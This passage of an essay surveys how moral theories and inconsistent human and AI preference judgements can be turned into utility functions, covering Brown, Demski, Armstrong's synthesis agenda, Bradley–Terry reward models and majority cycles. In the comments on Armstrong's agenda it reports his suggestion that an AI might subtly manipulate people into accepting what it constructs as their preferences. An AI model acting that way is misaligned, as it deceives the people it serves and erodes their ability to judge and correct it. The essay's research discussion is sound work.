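Absolute duties are harder to write into outcomes. Dreier's method gives them priority over everything else, which raises the same problem as giving survival absolute priority. With a finite penalty for killing, an AI would still accept a small enough chance of killing someone, and there may be no utility function that represents a strict priority.

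Brown proves exactly which theories can be represented by one complete ranking of worlds. The theory must permit the top-ranked options in every finite set and forbid the rest. This is possible if and only if the theory meets three conditions:

- Agent neutrality: if two people face the same options, the theory permits the same ones for both.
- No moral dilemmas: it always permits at least one option.
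- Dominance: if it permits x and forbids y in one situation, it never permits y when x is available.

To construct the ranking, we count x as at least as good as y if the theory permits x when only x and y are available. The ranking is complete because the theory permits at least one option in every pair. To see why it is transitive, suppose that the theory permits z when the only alternative is y, and permits y when the only alternative is x, but forbids z when the only alternative is x:

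1. Between x and z, the theory permits only x. By dominance, it must forbid z when all three are available.
2. It must then forbid y as well. If it permitted y and forbade z, dominance would make it forbid z against y alone, but it permits z there.
3. By the same reasoning, it must forbid x. The theory would then forbid all three options, which is a moral dilemma.

Theories that fail each condition are easy to find. A theory that forbids killing one person to stop two killings, for example, fails agent neutrality. Brown considers replacing worlds with pairs, each consisting of a world and a person, so that "Ann 1 for Ann" and "Ann 1 for Ben" have different places in the ranking. But Ann never chooses between a world paired with herself and a world paired with Ben. Many rankings differ only in such comparisons, and replacing one with another would not change what anyone should do. Brown concludes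 that none of them is *the* good that everyone should maximise. This matters less to an engineer, who needs only a ranking that leads to the right actions.

A theory that absolutely forbids violating rights fails the second condition if someone can't avoid violating at least one. Letting some options be incomparable doesn't help, because a partial ordering of finitely many options always leaves at least one that no other option beats. Martin Peterson has suggested ranking the options in a cycle, so that each is worse than another and all are therefore wrong. No utility function could represent such a cycle, and an AI in this kind of dilemma would still have to do something, even if only by default. Brown finds moral dilemmas implausible and doesn't mind excluding them.

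Brown's example of a theory that fails dominance permits any act that produces at least 80 per cent as much well-being as every alternative. If the options produce 100, 80 and 120, the theory forbids the second, because 80 per cent of 120 is 96. If we replace the third option with one that produces 60, the theory permits both the first and the second.

A partial ordering can represent this theory. It ranks one option above another only if the second produces less than 80 per cent as much well-being as the first, so 120 units of well-being are better than 80, but 100 is unranked against both. This is a semiorder, except that the threshold is a percentage rather than a fixed amount. Total well-being is a compatible utility function, and an AI that maximised it would always choose the option with 120. It would never do anything the theory forbids, but it would never use the permission to do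 less than the best. That seems acceptable, because the usual reason for this permission is that morality shouldn't demand too much of people.

### Whose ranking should the AI use?

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a traveller called Jim who meets an army captain about to kill ten innocent people. The captain offers to spare the other nine if Jim kills one of them. Dietrich and List use the case to show how the same outcome can be right for one person to choose and wrong for another. If Jim has an absolute duty not to kill, he must refuse, although the captain will then kill all ten. The captain has the same duty, so he may not choose that outcome.

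If an AI were in Jim's position, its choice would depend on whose ranking it used. It would kill one person if it used a bystander's ranking, but refuse if it used one based on its own duty not to kill. It would also kill one person if it used the captain's ranking, because the captain's duty is only to avoid killing people himself.

Partiality creates the same problem. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Sergio can rescue only one of two groups of drowning people. Your child is in one group, and the other is somewhat larger. Sergio ought to rescue the larger group, but you ought to prefer that he rescue your child's. An AI in Sergio's place would rescue your child's group if it acted on your preferences, and the larger group if it did what Sergio ought to do.

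Dearnaley's ordering contains only what the great majority agree on, which favours the bystander's ranking. Nearly everyone is a bystander to any particular killing, and most bystanders would presumably prefer one death to ten. Compatibility would then require the AI to accept the captain's offer, unless people think it matters that an AI does the killing. They may well think so, but evolution can't have given them an intuition specifically about machines. If the shared ordering leaves this comparison open, a compatible AI may either kill or refuse. Someone who wants an AI that never kills would have to add that duty as a separate rule about its own actions.

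Describing outcomes in more detail also makes it less clear what people have already judged. Suppose each of the six worlds could come about in three ways: people choose it freely, it happens by accident, or an AI imposes it. That gives 18 outcomes and 153 pairs. If the person's nine original comparisons hold however the worlds come about, they settle 81 of these pairs. In one of them, flourishing imposed by an AI is ranked above today's world freely chosen by people. Many people who say that flourishing is better than today's world would reject that comparison.

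In principle, the original outcomes were complete and included how they came about. But people can judge only short descriptions, and they fill in the missing details with what they consider normal. An AI that applied F ≻ S to every version of the two worlds would assume more agreement than people gave. If it applied the comparison only to the versions people had in mind, it could rank the others in any order, and those may include most of what a powerful AI could bring about.

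### Preferences about events

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, argues in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) that preferences don't need to be defined over complete worlds. He criticises the view that a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, that a utility function assigns a number to each world, and that a computer program could calculate that number to any degree of accuracy. On this view, someone who cares about beauty needs a utility function that can detect beauty in a description of particles.

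Demski's alternative comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. People assign values directly to events, such as "humanity flourishes" or "I take the last apple". An event can leave any number of details open, and there may be no description so complete that nobody could add to it. The values only have to fit together. If A and B can't both happen, P is probability and V is value, then

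V(A or B) = [P(A) × V(A) + P(B) × V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

This formula helps explain why comparisons of coarse outcomes may not carry over to finer ones. Suppose a person gives today's world a value of 0, freely chosen flourishing a value of 1, and imposed flourishing a value of −1. If they think that flourishing, if it happens, has a 90 per cent chance of being freely chosen, its value as an event is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, so they rank flourishing above today's world. An AI that could bring about only the imposed kind would be wrong to rely on this ranking. An AI that assigned the same values to both kinds, but thought imposed flourishing more likely than freely chosen flourishing, would rank flourishing below today's world. A compatibility condition for events would therefore have to specify whose probabilities it uses.

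Events also let people judge the strange world, N. Someone who knew every detail of N might have no intuition about it but still have a view about the event "an AI turns the world into something nobody understands".

In Demski's main example, you get 10 units of utility if you ever press a button and −10 if you never do. A program that reads the history of a world day by day can't calculate this utility for a world where you never press the button, because however long the program runs, you might still press the button later. But you can estimate the utility without reading the whole history. Suppose you start with a 1/4 chance of pressing the button on the first day, 1/8 on the second, 1/16 on the third and so on, which leaves a 1/2 chance that you never press it. The expected utility is 0. After one day without pressing the button, the chance that you never will is 2/3, so the expected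 utility falls to about −3.3. After two days it is −6. Pressing the button raises it to 10, so you should press it at once.

A critical review posted under the essay objects that this doesn't always work. Suppose you press the button on day n if a randomly chosen computer program stops after exactly n steps. We can simulate each day, but no method can calculate the probability that you ever press the button, because that would require knowing how likely a random program is to stop. The reviewer also thinks the essay only hints at how an agent should describe events and revise the values it assigns them as it learns. Demski later acknowledged combining separate points into a false dichotomy. One can assign utilities to events without caring whether a utility function on worlds is computable.

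Demski finds it hard to believe that people have even an approximate utility function, but easier to believe that they have expectations about events. That seems right as a description of what people can judge, but Jeffrey and Bolker's axioms still require a complete and transitive ranking of events. A person whose judgements contain gaps or cycles violates these axioms, and Demski accepts that real people would not satisfy them.

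## How can inconsistent judgements be made into a utility function?

Describing outcomes more fully removes some cycles, but not all of them. In the mere addition paradox and Nebel's series of pains, no missing detail explains the conflict. Anyone who builds a utility function from such judgements therefore needs a view about which are mistakes. The simplest methods merge the outcomes in a cycle, reverse a few judgements or average over all the judgements. Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, began with the more basic question of what a person's preferences are.

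### Why behaviour doesn't settle the question

An AI might try to work out what people want by watching what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this is impossible without further assumptions. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The AI sees only the behaviour and has to infer both.

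Any reward function can fit any behaviour, given a strange enough planner (the process that turns preferences into choices). Someone who always chooses flourishing (F) over today's world (S) may prefer F, or may prefer S and always choose the option they like less. We can't find out which by watching them for longer, because both explanations predict the same choices.

We would normally reject the second explanation as needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function, and find that some absurd explanations are among the simplest:

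- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces their behaviour regardless.
- The person gets a reward for whatever they actually do, and maximises reward perfectly.
- The person gets a penalty for whatever they actually do, and minimises reward perfectly.

Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of the behaviour, whereas a realistic one also has to separate the person's goals from their biases. Reversing both the reward function and the planner in the realistic explanation gives an opposite explanation that is about as complex. An AI that chose the wrong explanation could do great harm. Whatever the AI does, its loss is at least half the largest possible loss under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

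Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs "normative assumptions", such as assumptions about what counts as a mistake. Resolving a cycle of judgements also requires such assumptions, because the judgements alone don't show which one the person should give up. People seem to share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational.

### Armstrong's synthesis of partial preferences

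In 2019, Armstrong proposed a research agenda for constructing one person's utility function at a particular time. Its main normative assumption is that preferences are found in people's mental models and not in their behaviour. The construction has six steps:

1. Collect partial preferences. Each one compares two imagined situations that differ in a single respect, such as being rich and being poor, and has a weight for how strongly the person feels. Short hypothetical questions bring these out, ideally without changing the person's values.
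2. Work out what the person's concepts refer to, by finding what they reliably track in the world.
3. Sort the preferences into categories. Wanting to understand black holes is about the person's own identity, for example, while wanting somebody to understand them is about the world. Others are meta-preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer.
4. Group similar preferences and extend each group to all possible worlds. A fear of being mugged might become a dislike of violence and theft everywhere.
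5. Put the extended preferences on a common scale, multiply them by their weights and add them up.
6. Use meta-preferences to adjust the weights. Someone who wants to be more generous, for example, would have their generous preferences count for more.

The fifth step removes cycles by adding the extended preferences together. Each one gives every world a number, so their sum does too. One example is the person who trades freedom, cohesion and wealth consistently within each of three tasks but has a cycle overall. The functions f + c, c + 2w and 2f + w fit the three tasks, where f, c and w are the amounts of the three goods. Their sum is 3f + 2c + 3w, which has no cycle. But in this sum one unit of freedom is worth one of wealth, although the person considered it worth two. If the first function had ten times the weight, the sum would be 12f + 11c + 3w, and a unit of freedom would be worth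 four of wealth.

The result therefore depends heavily on the common scale. Armstrong suggests choosing the scale on principled grounds or using trade-offs that people already make in their mental models, but in this example those trade-offs conflict.

Armstrong also gives less weight to preferences about extreme situations, because familiar concepts may no longer apply there. Ambiguous extreme situations might get a small penalty that other considerations could outweigh. The penalty would make an AI slightly reluctant to bring about the strange world, N, but that reluctance would come from the designers.

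Armstrong accepts that human preferences are far from being a utility function, but wants to construct one from them because utility functions tend to stay stable when an AI modifies itself. He aims for an adequate function rather than an elegant or unique one, and hopes that different ways of carrying out the steps would all avoid disaster. For instance, a strong preference against killing everyone should outweigh a bad extrapolation from preferences about pain. Armstrong gave the agenda at least a 10 per cent chance of leading to a safe AI.

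Commenters had doubts about extending preferences to all worlds. One of them valued positive conscious experiences, but didn't know how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system contained a mind having one. This is a hard philosophical problem, and the commenter didn't see how standard machine learning could solve it. Armstrong agreed that machine learning couldn't yet do so, but thought the problem belonged to the second step, where the AI works out what concepts mean. Moving the problem there doesn't make it easier, because a person's concept of consciousness may work well enough for other people and animals without determining whether a strange machine counts as conscious.

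Another commenter argued that the AI would have no "actual preferences" to check its answer against, because preferences exist only relative to some way of modelling a person. Armstrong partly agreed, and described the aim as a good approximation that covers the contradictions and uncertainties in what people want. He had also suggested that an AI might subtly manipulate people into accepting the result, because people tend to rebel when a machine tells them what they really want. A third commenter objected that people would trust the AI even less if they discovered the manipulation.

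### From partial preferences to numbers

Armstrong also built toy models of parts of this process. The first could compare only two types of situation, so it couldn't express "the more people smile, the better". The next used a preorder, which is a transitive "at least as good as" relation that can leave pairs unranked. Armstrong turned it into utilities as follows:

1. Treat all the outcomes in a cycle as equally good.
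2. Link two outcomes if one is better than the other and nothing lies between them.
3. Divide the outcomes into groups that are connected by links.
4. In each group, choose utilities that minimise the sum of the squared gaps across links. The average gap must be 2, the average utility must be 0, and no outcome may have a lower utility than one it is better than.

The six-world example has four links: F to S, C to S, S to D and D to E. All the gaps can be exactly 2, which gives these utilities:

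| F | C | S | D | E | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.4 | −1.6 | −3.6 | 0 |

The function is compatible with the person's ordering. N has no links, so it forms its own group and gets 0, which puts it just below today's world. That placement results only from the rule that every group averages zero.

A commenter pointed out that this rule can have bad results. Someone might prefer more social connection when everyone's basic needs are met, and prefer a good safety net when living in extreme poverty. These preferences concern different sets of worlds, so the method gives the good worlds and the bad worlds the same average utility. Similarly, if a person ranked only F above C and D above E, F and D would each get a utility of 1, and C and E would each get −1. The method would then rate lasting subjugation as highly as flourishing with freedom, and higher than flourishing with cohesion.

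Armstrong later abandoned this version because preorders allow too many different structures and need a complicated procedure to produce utilities. *Toy model piece #4* instead represents a partial preference by a one-to-one map from each world to a slightly worse one, such as the same world with one fewer person. Following the map from world to world produces either a chain or a cycle. The difference in utility between two worlds in a chain depends on the number of steps between them, while all worlds in a cycle have the same utility.

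One reader asked how to represent a preference for apples over both bananas and peaches, since a one-to-one map can't pair apples with both. Armstrong suggested splitting it into two partial preferences. The six-world ordering would also need splitting, because F and C are both directly above S. The revised model doesn't compare worlds in different chains. Armstrong reports that extending it to a utility function over all worlds fails when different partial preferences have to be combined.

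### Merging the members of a cycle

Both toy models give every member of a cycle the same utility. To apply this to any list of judgements, we put two outcomes on the same level if a chain of strict judgements leads from each to the other. The levels can't form a cycle, so a utility function can represent their order. A computer can find the levels quickly even for a very long list.

Merging avoids an arbitrary choice about which judgement to reject. It also protects an AI from being exploited, since an AI that finds A, A+ and Z equally good won't pay to exchange one for another. But the AI then disregards all three judgements, even though giving up any one of them would remove the inconsistency.

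The loss can be very large. In Nebel's series of 26 pains, merging puts a year of agony (outcome 1) on the same level as 34 million years of mild discomfort (outcome 26). A year of agony plus $1 also joins this level, because it is better than outcome 2 and worse than outcome 26, so the extra dollar no longer affects the ranking.

A single mistake can have the same effect. In Regenwetter and colleagues' example, choosing 0 over 101 would put all 102 numbers on one level.

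### Reversing as few judgements as possible

We could instead choose the ranking that contradicts the fewest judgements. In the example with 102 numbers, this reverses the slip and leaves everything else unchanged. The method makes sense if mistakes are rare and independent. If a person gets one comparison in ten wrong, each judgement that a ranking contradicts makes their answers nine times less likely under that ranking, so the ranking with the fewest contradictions is the most probable.

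There may be several such rankings. For the mere addition paradox there are three:

| Ranking | Judgement reversed |
|---|---|
| Z, A+, A | A million wonderful lives are better than 100 million barely worthwhile ones |
| A, Z, A+ | Making everyone happier and adding worthwhile lives is an improvement |
| A+, A, Z | More welfare, equally shared among the same number of people, is an improvement |

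These correspond to three different positions in population ethics, and we can't choose between them by counting reversed judgements. If people can say how strongly they hold each judgement, we could instead minimise the total strength of the reversed ones.

Finding the best ranking is also computationally hard. Twenty outcomes have about 2.4 billion billion possible rankings. A computer can avoid checking them all by finding the best ranking of every subset, working from small subsets to large ones. There are only about a million subsets of 20 outcomes, but more than a billion billion of 60. The general problem is NP-hard, even if the person has judged every pair. No one knows a method guaranteed to solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the number of outcomes, and finding one would provide such methods for a huge class of other problems that also lack them. Approximate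 methods exist, but an AI that used one might reverse more judgements than necessary.

Even the ranking that contradicts the fewest judgements can be unreasonable when the mistakes are systematic. Suppose someone judges all 325 pairs in Nebel's series, preferring the shorter, more intense pain when two outcomes are neighbours and the milder pain otherwise. Ranking the outcomes from mildest to most intense contradicts 25 judgements, but a ranking that begins 25, 26, 23, 24, 21, 22 and continues in this way contradicts only 12. No ranking can do better, because outcomes 1, 2 and 3 form a cycle, as do 3, 4 and 5, and so on up to 23, 24 and 25. These 12 cycles share no judgements, and any ranking must contradict at least one judgement in each. In the ranking with 12 contradictions, going from outcome 24 to 25 is an improvement but going from 25 to 26 is not, which hardly anyone would accept on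 reflection.

### Least-squares fitting

*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) avoids this computational problem by using the strength of each judgement. If someone judges x better than y by an amount s, the utilities should ideally satisfy U(x) − U(y) = s. When no function satisfies all these equations, the paper uses the function that minimises the sum of the squared errors, which requires only an ordinary linear regression.

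Suppose a person judges A better than B by 3, B better than C by 2, and C better than A by 1. When the person has compared every pair, an outcome's utility is the total by which it wins minus the total by which it loses, divided by the number of outcomes. A wins by 3 and loses by 1, so its utility is 2/3. B and C each have a utility of −1/3.

| Judgement | Stated strength | Best fit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
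| A over B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B over C | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C over A | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Sum of squares | 14 | 2 | 12 |

The stated strengths add up to 6 around the cycle. The gaps in any utility function add up to zero around a cycle, so the method must remove all 6, by subtracting 2 from each judgement. Jiang and colleagues prove that judgements always separate this way into a fitted part and a cyclic part, and that the squares of the two parts add up to the sum of the original squares. They use the size of the cyclic part as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. Here 12 of the 14 units of squared preference are cyclic, so the ranking is very unreliable.

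The best fit also isn't compatible with two of the person's three judgements, because it reverses C over A and makes B and C equal. Reversing only C over A, the weakest judgement, would have kept the other two and produced the ranking A, B, C.

Least squares does better on the series of pains. If all 325 judgements have a strength of 1, milder outcomes get higher utilities, except that outcomes 1 and 2 tie, as do outcomes 25 and 26. This happens because the many comparisons between distant outcomes outweigh those between neighbours.

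Jiang and colleagues also distinguish local from global inconsistency. In local inconsistency, three outcomes form a cycle. For example, food critics may not agree on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, though nearly all of them prefer caviar to any of the three. A ranking can then be reliable for very different things but unreliable for similar ones. Global inconsistency appears only in longer cycles. If someone compares four outcomes in a ring and judges each better than the next, the four form a cycle but no three of them do.

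The method can reverse judgements even when there is no cycle, which is a serious flaw for Dearnaley's purposes. Suppose A is better than B by 1, B is better than C by 10, and A is better than C by 1. The strengths are inconsistent, since 1 + 10 ≠ 1, but the order A, B, C agrees with all three judgements. The least-squares utilities are 2/3 for A, 3 for B and −11/3 for C, which ranks B above A. To get a compatible function, an engineer would have to require U(x) > U(y) for every judgement that x is better than y, except those that are part of a cycle, and minimise the errors subject to that constraint.

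### The Bradley–Terry model

People rarely state the strength of a preference, but we can estimate it from how often they choose one thing over another. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the standard way of doing this in 1952. If r is the score that the model gives to each option, the probability that someone chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y)))).

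Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent and a gap of 3 gives 95 per cent.

Language model developers use this formula to train reward models. People or other AIs compare two responses to the same prompt, and a neural network learns to score responses so that the chosen one tends to score higher. Training adjusts the network to reduce the sum of −log P(chosen over rejected) across all comparisons. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes training language models on such scores as the standard approach.

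The gaps between scores measure how reliably people choose one option over another, which may have little to do with how much better that option is. Suppose 95 per cent of answers favour flourishing over today's world, and 95 per cent favour today's world over extinction. Both gaps are about 2.9, so today's world scores halfway between flourishing and extinction. An AI that maximised the expected score would trade today's world for a 51 per cent chance of flourishing and a 49 per cent chance of extinction. If everyone gave the same answer, the best-fitting gap would be infinite, and the gap produced in practice would depend on details of the training.

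The model also cannot represent incomparable options. Suppose people divide evenly over whether the city should open a hospice or a school, because they can't compare them. Bradley–Terry gives the two equal scores. Now suppose 95 per cent of people choose a slightly larger hospice over the original one. Under the model, 95 per cent would also choose the larger hospice over the school. But if the hospice and the school really are incomparable, such a small improvement should still leave people about evenly divided.

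If we fit the model to equal numbers of answers about all three pairs, it gets each of them wrong:

| Choice | People's answers | Best Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| Larger hospice over original hospice | 95% | 79% |
| Larger hospice over school | 50% | 66% |
| School over original hospice | 50% | 66% |

In 2021–22, a participant in AI Safety Camp, a research programme for people entering the field, tested how the method handles inconsistent answers. The participant used the Bradley–Terry formula to train a small neural network on comparisons between items in an ordered list. When the comparisons were consistent, the network learned the right order and spaced the items about equally. It still learned the right order when 10 per cent of the choices were random. When some neighbouring items formed a cycle, the network gave them very similar scores and ranked the rest sensibly.

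The participant suggested that people may confuse outcomes because the outcomes' utilities are close, in which case it would be correct to give them similar scores. This is plausible for a cycle among outcomes of similar utility, but agony and mild discomfort also belong to a cycle. A commenter noted that a table of scores would have worked as well as a neural network on such a small problem. The participant replied that a network can also score items that were not in its training data. The same commenter found it "kind of scary" to approximate highly inconsistent preferences with a utility function, and suggested that an AI might point out the inconsistencies and ask people to resolve them.

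### Preference models that allow cycles

AI judges now make many of the comparisons used to train and test language models, and their judgements contain cycles too. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) asked several models to compare long answers to questions. The rate of cycles was 4.7 per cent for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama 4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5, compared with 25 per cent for random judgements.

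*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaces each response's single score with a list of numbers. In the simplest version, each response is an arrow from the centre of a circle, and it beats any response whose arrow is less than half a turn anticlockwise from its own. Three responses whose arrows are a third of a turn apart therefore form a cycle. If the arrows have length 1, each response beats the next about 70 per cent of the time.

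The researchers tested their model on cycles they had constructed from ratings of honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and instruction-following. It predicted 100 per cent of the comparisons correctly, compared with between 50 and 63 per cent for Bradley–Terry models. No single score could exceed 67 per cent, because it must get at least one comparison wrong in every three-way cycle. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, the average score rose from 74.9 to 82.3 per cent for a small language model but only from 90.6 to 91.9 per cent for a larger one.

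Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, point out that arrows are bad at representing an option that beats everything else. On a circle, no arrow can beat all three members of a cycle, because the three don't fit into one half of the circle. More dimensions help, but for any fixed number, there is some cycle for which no arrow can beat every member. Huang and colleagues therefore add an ordinary score to the arrows. Their model resembles the least-squares decomposition and can represent the judgements about A, B and C exactly. The scores contribute gaps of 1, 0 and −1, and the cyclic part adds 2 to each judgement, for totals of 3, 2 and 1.

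The practical gains were small. On RewardBench 2, a harder test, the combined model scored 57.6 per cent with a small language model, against 56.4 for the best alternative, and 71.0 per cent with a larger one, against 70.1. Huang and colleagues emphasise its results on questions with several equally good answers, where it scored 39.2 per cent with the small model, against 37.3 for Bradley–Terry, and 74.5 per cent with the larger one, against 73.5. These four percentages are consistent with a set of 102 questions, so the improvements may be two questions for the small model and one for the larger.

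A model that keeps the cycles doesn't produce a utility function, so the AI needs another way to choose. Zhang and colleagues look for a policy that no other policy beats on average, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. For the judgements about A, B and C, this policy chooses A a third of the time, B a sixth of the time and C half the time. C is the most common choice because it beats A, although least squares ranks it joint last. Choosing at random may be acceptable for responses to a prompt, but if people's judgements about the future of humanity formed a cycle, few would want an AI to choose that future by lottery.

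Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, explain inconsistent choices as a mixture of several consistent orderings. They asked seven language models to compare every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks. In one task, which used dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

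The researchers tested for strong stochastic transitivity. This condition requires that if x beats y at least half the time, and y beats z at least half the time, then x beats z at least as often as x beats y and at least as often as y beats z. Any model with one score per item and independent random noise satisfies it. The language models' choices violated it by more than chance would explain, even when the wording and option order were held fixed.

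Incomparable options also violate the condition, so this doesn't show that the models have cyclical values. The larger hospice beats the original 95 per cent of the time, and the original ties with the school, but the larger hospice beats the school only half the time. A mixture of two orderings can reproduce this pattern. If one puts both hospices above the school, the other puts both below it, and each applies half the time, people remain evenly divided after the hospice is enlarged. The two orderings work like the set of utility functions in a multi-utility representation, except that each also has a probability.

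Chawla and colleagues found that mixtures of orderings often predicted new choices better than a single ordering. In the car dilemmas, the effective number of orderings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and was 2.6 for human participants. But the orderings don't necessarily represent values. Cities have only one correct order by population, yet OLMo 3 7B's answers about population also required an effective 4.9 orderings, presumably because it didn't know the populations.

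The orderings are also hard to identify from pairwise choices. If half of all answers follow the ranking A, B, C and half follow C, B, A, every pair divides evenly. The same happens if half follow B, A, C and half follow C, A, B. Chawla and colleagues can infer a mixture only because they assume each ordering produces choices according to a version of the Bradley–Terry formula. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a more general proof that pairwise comparisons can't show how preferences differ among the people who provide them, and that researchers need rankings of at least three responses.

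## How can many people's orderings be combined?

An AI that affects many people needs some way to combine their orderings. The most cautious rule ranks one outcome above another only if everyone does. It never creates a cycle, but it leaves a pair of outcomes unranked whenever people disagree about them. Majority voting ranks almost every pair, but it can create cycles even when each voter is consistent. Other rules rank a pair even if a small minority disagrees, or compare how much different people gain and lose.

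### Unanimity and majority voting

Suppose three people rank three flourishing worlds, A, B and C, and agree that extinction, E, is worse than all of them:

| Person | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, E |
| 2 | B, C, A, E |
| 3 | C, A, B, E |

They agree on only three comparisons: A ≻ E, B ≻ E and C ≻ E. A partial ordering based on unanimity therefore leaves A, B and C unranked against each other and is compatible with any utility function that gives E the lowest number.

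Majority voting ranks every pair of outcomes. Persons 1 and 3 prefer A to B, persons 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and persons 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, and no utility function is compatible with them. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. The academic's choice of meeting places has the same structure, except that in the voting example three people hold the three rankings.

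Unanimity can't produce a cycle if each person's ordering is transitive. If everyone ranks x above y and y above z, everyone also ranks x above z, so the shared ordering is transitive too.

This holds only if people with no view count as withholding their agreement. If we instead rank x above y whenever somebody does and nobody objects, the result can contain a cycle. Suppose one person judges only that x ≻ y, another only that y ≻ z, and a third only that z ≻ x. Nobody objects to any of these judgments, so the combined ranking includes all three.

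Adding people can remove comparisons from the unanimous ordering but can't add any, because everyone has to agree on each comparison. A fourth person who ranked extinction first would remove all three comparisons in the example. In a large group, even rare dissent can remove most comparisons. If each person independently has a 1 per cent chance of rejecting a comparison, the chance that everyone accepts it is 37 per cent for 100 people and 0.004 per cent for 1,000.

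A survey can't establish that everyone agrees, either. If 1 per cent of humanity (about 80 million people) rejected a comparison, a random sample of 300 people would miss all of them 5 per cent of the time. Real samples are usually worse than random ones. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) points out that people who refuse to answer often differ from those who take part, and that collecting more data doesn't remove this bias.

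### Tolerating a small minority

A less demanding rule might rank x above y if at least 90 per cent of people do. One careless or eccentric person then can't veto a ranking, and the ordering needn't shrink as the group grows. Dearnaley's phrase "great majority" suggests a rule of this kind.

Even a high threshold can produce a cycle. Suppose ten people rank ten outcomes. One person ranks them in order from 1 to 10, another starts at 2 and puts 1 last, another starts at 3 and ends with 1 and 2, and so on. Nine people rank outcome 1 above 2, nine rank 2 above 3, and so on through 9 above 10, but nine also rank 10 above 1.

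A cycle of k outcomes can't occur if each comparison in it requires the support of more than (k − 1)/k of the people. Fewer than 1/k of the people would then reject any one comparison, so even if no two comparisons were rejected by the same person, someone would be left who accepted all k. Nobody with a consistent ordering can accept a whole cycle. In the six-world example, any threshold above five sixths, or about 83 per cent, therefore prevents the cycle. With a million outcomes, the threshold would have to be so high that one dissenter in a million could block a comparison.

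Even without a cycle, the ordering may include comparisons that fall short of the threshold. If 90 per cent of people rank x above y and 90 per cent rank y above z, as few as 80 per cent might rank x above z. A compatible utility function must still put x above z.

Who is in the minority also matters. If 95 per cent of people prefer a world in which they exploit the other 5 per cent, a 90 per cent threshold includes that preference in the ordering. A unanimity rule excludes it because the victims object, but also excludes the judgement that exploitation is worse, because the majority disagrees.

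### Following what society agrees on

More than three years before Dearnaley, Korinek and Balwit (2022) proposed a similar condition in *Aligned with Whom?*. They distinguish direct alignment, in which an AI pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it also considers everyone else it affects. In one example, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network. He finds that it increases political polarisation, but he does nothing about it. The system is directly aligned with Mark's goals, but it isn't socially aligned.

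If society had a complete ordering, a socially aligned AI could follow it. Since people disagree, Korinek and Balwit use a partial ordering, which ranks choices only where people generally agree. An AI violates social alignment if it makes a choice that contradicts this ordering. They suggest that near-universal agreement is enough, so that a few dissenters can't remove judgements such as "it is good to save lives".

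It matters that the rule requires only near-universal agreement, because social alignment would mean very little under strict unanimity. Any preference that everyone shares is also part of Mark's own ordering, so an AI that followed his ordering perfectly would never contradict the unanimous one, however much it harmed others. The rule can distinguish direct from social alignment only if it can override Mark's preferences.

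Dearnaley wants to base the ordering on people's evolved intuitions, whereas Korinek and Balwit base theirs on whatever a society now agrees on, including its laws. Their ordering can therefore include recent rights such as the European Union's "right to be forgotten". They think rights suit a partial ordering well because rights settle some choices and leave many others open.

Korinek and Balwit expect larger groups to agree on less. A company's staff and shareholders may all want its AI to take customers from a rival. The country as a whole has no such preference, but it allows competition, so the AI can be aligned with the country while harming the rival. Their examples of what nearly everyone in the world agrees on include avoiding extinction and keeping people involved in the most momentous decisions of autonomous weapons.

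Korinek and Balwit also treat gaps in the ordering differently from Dearnaley. Sometimes people disagree about a choice but agree that operators should be free to make it, as with the design of a new product. In other cases any choice would be contentious, and Korinek and Balwit want political institutions to resolve the conflict and extend the ordering. Dearnaley's definition leaves both kinds of gap to the AI's designers.

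### How often majorities form cycles

Developers often train a language model's reward model on comparisons from many people, so majority cycles could affect systems already in use. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) examines when a reward model can give the higher score to whichever of two responses most people prefer. This requirement is the compatibility condition applied to majority judgements, so for a finite set of responses, only a majority cycle can rule out such a reward model.

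If there are no exact ties, it is enough to look for cycles of three. Suppose w beats x, x beats y, y beats z and z beats w. If y beats w, then w, x and y form a cycle. If w beats y, then w, y and z form one. The same step shortens any longer cycle.

People can rank three responses in six ways, and the share of people who hold each ranking describes a population. When Liu and colleagues chose these shares at random, about 6 per cent of populations had a majority cycle. The probability of a cycle rises quickly with the number of responses, and they prove that it approaches 1.

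If three people each rank three responses at random, 12 of the 216 combinations of rankings produce a cycle, or one in 18. Thirty responses can be split into ten separate groups of three, each with an independent one-in-18 chance of a cycle, so the probability of at least one cycle is at least 43 per cent. With 300 responses, it is more than 99 per cent. Liu and colleagues extend the result to responses that differ in popularity, as long as the differences stay within fixed limits.

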